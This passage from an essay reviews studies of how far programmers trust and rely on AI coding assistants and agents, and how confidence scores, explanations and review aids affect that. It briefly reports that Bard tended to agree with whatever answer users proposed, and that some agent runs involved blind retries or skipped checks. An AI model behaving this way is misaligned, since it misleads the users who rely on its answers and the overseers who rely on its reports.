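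The students had been warned that passing the tests doesn't prove a bug is fixed. They also rated the misleading suggestions lower than the correct ones, so many probably had some doubts. But the easiest check was to run the tests, which could not expose the mistake. More experienced students did no better at recognising misleading suggestions.

Whether such a tool helps depends on how often it is right. If half of its suggestions were correct, then at the rates in the table students would fix 59% of the bugs, compared with 38% without the tool, and submit wrong repairs for 37%, compared with 25%. They fix more bugs with the tool if more than about 22% of its suggestions are correct, but they submit fewer wrong repairs only if more than about 68% are. Between those two figures, the tool increases both correct and wrong repairs, so a team has to decide how much worse a wrong repair is than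 an unfixed bug.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Repair*, found similarly mixed results in an earlier experiment. Repair tools helped participants fix more bugs but also made their patches less likely to be correct. Participants spent longer checking incorrect patches but were still easily misled.

### Less trust and more use

Neither repair experiment shows whether people who were misled had trusted the tool too much. In *Take It, Leave It, or Fix It*, Qian and Wexler (2024) measured both trust and behaviour. They gave 76 Google engineers a ten-question multiple-choice exam on the company's Java coding rules. For half the questions, participants could first use Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and then revise their answer with documentation or a search engine. For the other half, they could use documentation or a search engine first and then revise with Bard. After each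 question, they saw the correct answer.

Participants reported in the questionnaire that they trusted Bard less after the exam than before it. Yet they, particularly the novices, depended on it more as the exam went on. The researchers counted someone as trusting Bard if, for instance, they used only Bard or changed an answer after consulting it, but these actions are closer to reliance than to trust. Asking Bard a question takes little effort, so someone who has just seen it make a mistake may still find it worth asking again.

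The fall in trust could reflect better calibration, since most participants had little experience with such tools and saw some of Bard's errors. But lower trust didn't protect them from being misled. Experts were more likely than novices to reject Bard and less likely to use it to correct their own mistakes, but they were just as likely to follow it to a wrong answer. Novices gained from Bard on questions that asked them to criticise a piece of code, which the documentation didn't answer directly.

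Bard answered an average of 7.5 of the ten questions correctly when the researchers gave it each question with all its options. Participants averaged 4.9. The exam software accidentally prevented them from copying the options, so many asked Bard whether a particular answer was right, and it tended to agree. Bard was therefore much less reliable when asked to confirm an answer than when asked to choose one. Even an accurate general opinion of Bard would not have helped participants decide how to phrase their questions.

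Participants spent more time on questions when they used Bard, but reported that it made them more productive and saved them mental effort. The paper also reports that they felt faster, but this result is doubtful because the average for that answer (0.04, with a standard deviation of 1.11) is too small for the reported significance.

### Feeling faster while working more slowly

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a clearer mismatch between how fast developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor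 with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. They could generally judge tasks fairly well, since their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But developers don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they have no direct way to notice that AI has slowed them down.

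Becker and colleagues asked developers about speed, not trust, and the developers don't seem to have trusted the generated code blindly. They accepted less than 44% of it, most reported making major changes to clean it up, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning it. They overestimated how much time they would save by asking for it. They were free to work without AI on any task, but in the recorded sessions where the researchers allowed it, they used it about 84% of the time.

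Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which would be a good reason to use it even if it took longer. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better, and the researchers warn against assuming it would also occur with small new projects or unfamiliar code. Earlier experiments on set tasks had found that AI made developers 21% and 56% faster.

By early 2026 the tools had improved and their effect had become harder to measure. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, returning developers took 18% less time (interval −38% to +9%) and new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%), but both intervals include zero.

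METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

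These omissions probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% of her time overall. If she leaves three of those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only 7%.

A refusal to work without AI is strong evidence of reliance, but it could come from well-founded trust, enjoyment or impatience with slower work. Many developers in the 2025 trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down, which is a reason not to assume that the trust is well founded. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

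One way to avoid the problem is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains a language model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot doesn't show how long the work would have taken without AI.

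A developer can also save time by leaving work for a colleague. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 companies that adopted AI assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry over to finished software. After companies adopted agents, code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Developers who skip a five-minute check because they expect a reviewer to catch any problems feel faster, but they may not speed up the team. The records can't show whether developers did this or produced more code than reviewers could handle.

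### Which studies measured trust

| Study | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Gardella and colleagues | Questionnaire before and after each session | Accepted suggestions |
| Qian and Wexler | Questionnaire before and after the exam | Resources used and answers changed |
| Perry and colleagues | Ratings after the tasks | Copied output |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Not measured | Accepted suggestions |
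| Eladawy and colleagues | Not measured, though students rated the suggestions | Repairs submitted after seeing a suggestion |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 trial | Not measured, though developers estimated time saved | Accepted output and screen recordings |

Only Gardella and colleagues tested whether people's trust in the tool before using it predicted how much they relied on it. None of the researchers randomly varied participants' trust while keeping the tool the same. The experiments therefore show the effects of giving people a tool or a particular suggestion, but not the effects of trusting it more.

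The distinction matters most for the misleading repairs. Some of the 27 students who submitted one may have overtrusted the tool, but others may have doubted the suggestion and submitted it because they had nothing better. A warning might help students who believed the suggestion, while the others would need more time or a better test.

### Learning and skill

Relying on a tool could also change what a developer can do without it, but the experiments provide little evidence on this. Gardella and colleagues did not measure learning. Their students completed about 41% more tasks in the second session than in the first, but they may have become better at using Copilot rather than at programming.

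Some evidence suggests that correct suggestions can help people learn. Eladawy and colleagues report that students who received a correct repair understood the bug better. Students also got faster from one bug to the next, though not more accurate. But Eladawy and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a tool that pointed to the likely location of a bug weakened programmers' ability to detect faults. At Google, Qian and Wexler found that participants' scores did not improve during the exam, even though they saw an explanation after every question.

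All of these results cover a few hours at most, but the developer who feared losing "programming muscles" was worried about months or years. To test that fear, researchers could measure programmers' trust, randomly give half of them an assistant for several months, and then ask everyone to find faults in the same code without help. METR's experience suggests that it would be hard to find programmers willing to be assigned to the half without AI.

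A loss of skill would also change whether checking is worthwhile. In the first row of the checking table, the developer catches 70% of errors, so a five-minute check saves an expected 8.4 minutes. If she gets out of practice and catches only 35%, the check saves 4.2 minutes and is no longer worth making. She would then be right to merge the agent's changes unread, but she would lose an average of 12 minutes per change, compared with 8.6 minutes, including the check, when she caught 70% of errors.

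## Tests of ways to match trust to reliability

Developers who can't check everything need some sign of which code is likely to be wrong. Toolmakers can offer them a confidence score, an explanation, a quicker way to run the code, a warning or a record of what an agent did. Such an aid succeeds if it leads developers to accept more of the correct output and less of the wrong output, not if it only makes them trust the tool more.

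Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them correct, and a developer accepts them all. If a warning makes her reject a quarter of them at random, she accepts five fewer wrong suggestions but also 20 fewer correct ones. A researcher who counted only the wrong suggestions she accepted would call the warning a success. Each experiment below lasted a single session, so none shows whether a benefit lasts over weeks of use.

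### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model writes code one token at a time, a token being a word, a symbol or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a tool can turn the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a score. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, compared four main kinds of score:

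- **Average:** the mean of the token probabilities.
- **Product:** all the token probabilities multiplied together.
- **Stated confidence:** the number the model gives when asked how likely its code is to be right.
- **True or false:** the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its code is correct.

Suppose a line of the refund function has ten tokens. Nine have a probability of 99%, and the tenth, a `<` that should be `<=`, has 40%. The product of these probabilities is 37%, but the average is 93%, which obscures the low probability of the wrong token. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tries other measures, including the lowest token probability, which is 40% here.

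A score is well matched to correctness if, for example, 70% of the code with a score of 70% is right. Suppose three tools each write 100 functions, and each gets 60 right:

| | Scores shown | Correct functions | Average gap | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90% for 50 functions, 30% for the other 50 | 45 and 15 | 0 points | 0.375 |
| Tool B | 90% for all 100 | 60 | 30 points | −0.375 |
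| Tool C | 60% for all 100 | 60 | 0 points | 0 |

The average gap (the "expected calibration error") measures how far each score is, on average, from the share of functions that were correct at that score. The skill score is based on the squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 for correct code, 0 for wrong code), which averages 0.15 for Tool A, 0.33 for Tool B and 0.24 for Tool C. Skill is the fraction by which a tool lowers this average compared with always giving the overall success rate, as Tool C does, so Tool A's skill is (0.24 − 0.15)/0.24.

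In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile only for code less than 88% likely to be right. If the developer applies that threshold to each tool's scores, she merges five faulty functions unread with Tool A and 40 with Tool B. Tool C's scores are accurate on average, but she can't use them to choose which functions to check first.

Real scores in 2024 looked more like Tool B's. Spiess and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-3.5 and Codex, on writing functions, completing lines and repairing bugs. Only 52% of line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests. Without correction, the best skill score was about 0.05, and many were negative.

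Rescaling, which uses past scores and outcomes to correct new scores, cut the average gap from 0.32 to 0.03. Some of that improvement was not useful, because rescaling can turn a Tool B into a Tool C. The best result for line completion came from showing GPT-3.5 similar past completions, with their test results, before asking it to judge a new one. After rescaling, this method had a skill score of 0.15, close to the 0.13 that the website 538 reported for its World Cup forecasts.

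A vendor would need test results from each kind of work, though. When Spiess and colleagues took a correction fitted on line completions and applied it to whole functions, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28. The models they tested are old, but *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) still describes models' confidence as often failing to match whether code works. A score fitted to ordinary test results would also miss insecure code that passes the tests.

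No developers used the scores in Spiess's study, and a score that accurately reflects reliability doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an earlier experiment outside programming in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate. When answers had similar scores, people couldn't tell which were right.

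### Highlighting code that may need a change

A tool can also use probabilities to mark the parts of a suggestion that deserve attention. But a low probability often doesn't indicate a mistake. For example, a new variable could have many reasonable names, so each name has a low probability.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of highlighting in Codex's code suggestions. One marked tokens that Codex had given a low probability. The other marked tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when correcting the same code. Thirty employees of a large technology company each did three short Python tasks, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none. They had up to ten minutes per task, and every suggestion contained errors.

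| Average per task | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Participants were clearly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. The speed advantage of edit-based highlights over no highlights was less certain (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably reduced the measured benefit, because 70% of participants ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% with edit-based highlights.

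Participants also edited more of the tokens marked by the edit-based method, leaving 35% unchanged, compared with 54% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. Marking low-probability tokens made hardly any difference (74% left unchanged, compared with 77% without highlights).

This is good evidence that highlights can direct attention, but the edit-based ones had an unfair advantage. They were based on corrections people had already made to exactly the same code, so they nearly gave away the answer. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code nobody has corrected yet. Because every suggestion was faulty, the experiment also couldn't show whether highlights help people accept correct code.

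Highlights might also make people less careful with unmarked code, which a developer could easily assume is safe. In one task, deleting a single highlighted character was enough to pass the tests, but the code still failed on an unusual input. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights missed this failure, about the same share as in the other conditions. Those three submitted their code after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes for people who missed it with probability-based highlights and 7.5 for those who missed it with no highlights. These numbers are far too small to settle whether highlights make people less careful.

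Developers want such signals anyway. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (Koshchenko, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 professionals, who were particularly interested in seeing the quality of suggestions and hiding those below a confidence threshold. But if a tool's scores were like Tool B's, an 80% threshold would hide no suggestions.

### Explanations that persuade

The risk that a fluent explanation will persuade a developer without helping her judge the code also applies to comments and review advice.

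In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each participant saw ten short functions and was told to assume they were correct. Each function came with an assertion, written by an OpenAI model, about what must be true of the function's result, and participants judged whether the assertion was right. Some assertions came with a plain-English comment, which could be exact, too strict, too vague or wrong.

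Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, compared with 2.32 for Ana and 0 for Ben in the earlier example. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The most extreme results were for a function that finds the items two lists share. For that function, 92% of participants accepted a correct assertion, but only 10% rejected an incorrect one that failed when an item appeared twice in the first list.

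Comments didn't improve these judgements, even when they were exact. People were right 54% of the time with vague comments and 63% with no comments. That gap could be due to chance, but people did clearly worse with vague comments than with exact ones. Vague comments also raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. In the refund code, a vague comment might read "checks that recent purchases get a full refund", which sounds right whether or not day 30 counts as recent.

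Reading an exact comment added about 20 seconds to a judgement that otherwise took 94 seconds, and did not measurably improve accuracy. Time spent on the assertion itself may have been more useful. People who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while people who accepted one took 97. Ten other programmers thought aloud as they worked, and relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of 50 judgements. They got seven of those 12 wrong, and four of the other 38.

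The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models probably write fewer wrong ones, but that wouldn't necessarily help people recognise those that remain. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience with programming or language models made people more accurate.

In code review, explanations can raise trust without a matching change in decisions. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had 34 people, about half of them professional developers, review nine Python pull requests with advice from GPT-4o to accept or reject each one. The advice came alone, with reasons, or with reasons and further explanations attached to particular lines.

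Average trust on the TXAI scale was 3.41 out of 5 for bare advice, 3.77 with reasons and 3.99 with the full explanations. Only the difference between bare advice and full explanations was clear after correction for multiple comparisons. Agreement with the AI, however, was highest (89%) when people saw reasons without the full explanations. Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations led people to question the advice more. That would be an improvement if people questioned mostly bad advice, but agreement rates can't show which advice they questioned.

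The full explanations added an average of 473 words to about 320 words of reasons, yet review times did not clearly differ. Participants had to hover over highlighted code to see the longer text, so many probably read little of it. They may have trusted the system more because an explanation was available.

The experiment by Palod and colleagues measured exactly what an aid should change, although it used science and mathematics problems from an entrance exam rather than code. About 25 high-school graduates in each of five groups judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The last column follows from the paper's accuracy figures:

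| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more of both correct and wrong answers. Arguments for and against were the most promising aid, because they increased acceptance of correct answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. But the paper's conclusion that only this aid helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones is too strong. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so chance could easily produce a drop from 53% to 47%. Participants who saw the full reasoning also judged the same share of answers correctly (60%) as those who saw arguments for and against.

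The participants had little chance of solving the problems themselves, whereas a developer can usually run the code. An argument against the refund function might still help her decide what to run. For example, she might learn from it that the policy includes day 30.

### Making code quicker to check

Live programming continuously displays a program's values as it runs, which reduces the effort of checking code. A developer normally has to add print statements, run the program and match the output to the code. With a live display, the values appear beside each line and change as she edits.

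Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, gave eight people an AI assistant with a live display and nine people the same assistant with an ordinary "Run" button. Two of the 17 were professional engineers and the rest were students. Everyone received the same five suggestions for each of two tasks. None of the suggestions was correct for one task, finding the most common pair of letters in a text, and two were correct for the other, analysing a table of data about dogs.

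Six attempts to judge the suggestions failed, all in the group without the live display. Three people submitted a wrong solution to the letter task because they hadn't noticed that the code mishandled ties. Three ran out of time on the data task before they could decide which suggestions worked. Ferdowsi and colleagues count the first three as over-reliance and the other three as under-reliance.

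With so few people, the difference between three failures in nine and none in eight could be due to chance (p = 0.206 for each task). It's also questionable to call the second group of failures under-reliance, because those people were trying to check correct code without a good way to do so, rather than rejecting it out of distrust. The display may therefore have helped by making checking easier rather than by changing anyone's trust, and confidence in the solutions didn't clearly differ between the groups.

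The participants' behavior supports this explanation. Five of the eight people with the display found the problem with ties by looking at values inside the program, compared with one person in the other group. One person who missed the problem had relied on a false comment that the code handled ties correctly. The display didn't clearly change how long either task took, but it made the data task feel less demanding and less frustrating.

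A live display shows values only for the inputs a developer supplies, so she still has to think to try day 30. The code must also run on a small example, which is easy to arrange for one function but much harder for an agent's change to a dozen files.

### Friction, warnings and training

Some aids deliberately slow people down by making them work on the task before they see the AI's answer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence from AI decision aids that this reduced over-reliance but took more effort. A programming tool could ask the developer what the function should return on day 30 before showing her the code. Her answer would then serve as a test oracle that didn't come from the model.

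Forcing people to respond doesn't ensure that they think. In a pilot for the code-review experiment, Gao and colleagues noticed that some participants finished suspiciously fast, so they required everyone to give a written reason for each decision. One participant in the main study still finished in just over four minutes.

When over-reliance falls, people may also be relying less on good advice. According to Palod and colleagues, an earlier study found that several interventions reduced over-reliance on language models' advice but did not improve appropriate reliance. A warning that made developers reject suggestions at random would have the same effect.

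Security reminders may work better than general warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" because they suggest what to look for. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers manipulated ChatGPT's responses and tested security prompts and warnings. The prompts and guidelines reduced developers' use of insecure code.

Labels that identify AI-written code can also act as warnings. They seem to have done so in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, but they also increased mental workload. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that such a label may tire reviewers and lose its effect once nearly every change carries it. Many teams had probably reached that point by late 2026.

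There is less evidence on training. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite research showing that training helped people detect errors made by other AI systems. But the Google engineers who saw the correct answer after every exam question didn't improve their scores, so feedback alone may not be enough, at least within an hour or two. Training might work better if it taught people how a particular tool tends to fail. Bard, for example, tended to agree with whatever answer users proposed.

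### Aids for supervising agents

A developer supervising an agent can check its plan, its record of the work, its individual actions and the finished change. Much recent research builds or proposes ways to display these, but provides less evidence about whether the displays improve decisions.

**Plans** let a developer correct a misunderstanding before the agent writes any code. Agents usually present a plan as a block of text in a chat. The system in *Waypoint* (2026) instead divides it into editable parts, with assumptions the developer can challenge and conditions the finished work must meet. If the agent assumes that refunds end after 14 days, she can correct that one line and see whether the next version of the plan includes the change.

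In the study, 16 people used both Waypoint and agents' ordinary plan modes. A sample that small can reveal only a large difference in the most important outcome for such a system, which is how often people correct wrong assumptions without altering sound ones. A correct plan also doesn't prevent a typing error in the code.

**Records of the agent's work** can reveal problems that don't show in the finished code. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis in which 10.7% of successful runs involved poor working methods, such as retrying blindly or skipping checks. But the records are often too long to read. The system in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) turns them into a flowchart with a summary, and *AgentStepper* (2026) lets a developer step through them as if debugging a program. The AgentStepper study tested whether 12 students and doctoral candidates could understand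 what agents had done and find bugs in the agents. Understanding a run should help people judge its result, but a developer who followed every step could still lack facts needed to judge it, such as the shop's refund policy.

**Evidence attached to a change** is meant to give a reviewer the important parts of that record. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes short summaries in which every item links to the step it came from. In the earlier example, where the agent couldn't open the refund policy, the summary could include the failed attempt, and the reviewer could follow the link to confirm it.

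In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, a summary of the model's reasoning hardly changed how well people judged its answers, which is a reason to test such summaries before relying on them. A link to a failed command is better evidence than a description of reasoning, though, because the reviewer can check that the command failed. Rahman and colleagues found that practitioners considered their own independent reasoning more important than tests or explanations before approving an AI-authored change.

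*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) plans an experiment that could settle much of this. Developers will review agents' changes, seeing either the changed lines alone or those lines plus the original prompt, a short summary of the agent's reasons, or the full record. The researchers will measure defects found, false alarms, correct decisions and review time, so they can tell whether reviewers judge the changes better or are just more suspicious of all of them. *Diffs Are Cheap* gives the record to a second AI instead of a person. If this approach finds more defects, reviewers will have less to read, but they will have to decide how far to trust the second AI.

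**Selective requests for approval** would save the developer's attention for the actions that need it. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests per session, two of them dangerous. If she sees them all and catches 5% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, she will stop about one of the 20 dangerous actions in ten sessions. If a filter instead shows her only ten requests per session, including 90% of the dangerous ones, and she catches half of the dangerous ones she sees, she will stop about nine. The benefit depends on the filter's accuracy, because she never sees the dangerous requests it wrongly lets through.

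Agents need to ask about uncertain requirements as well as risky commands. Each question interrupts the developer, but an agent that continues on a wrong assumption may create more work later. If the agent asks only when its confidence is low, its confidence scores have to match correctness well, so the problem with Tool B applies here too.

In their delegation survey, Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. More than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Limits and an undo command reduce the harm from misplaced trust, although they don't make trust more accurate. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, the five-minute check in the earlier example saves an average of 8.4 minutes if each missed error wastes an hour, but only 1.4 minutes if undoing the change limits the loss to ten minutes. But undoing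 a change can't make a leaked password secret again, and it helps with a silent defect only after somebody notices the defect.
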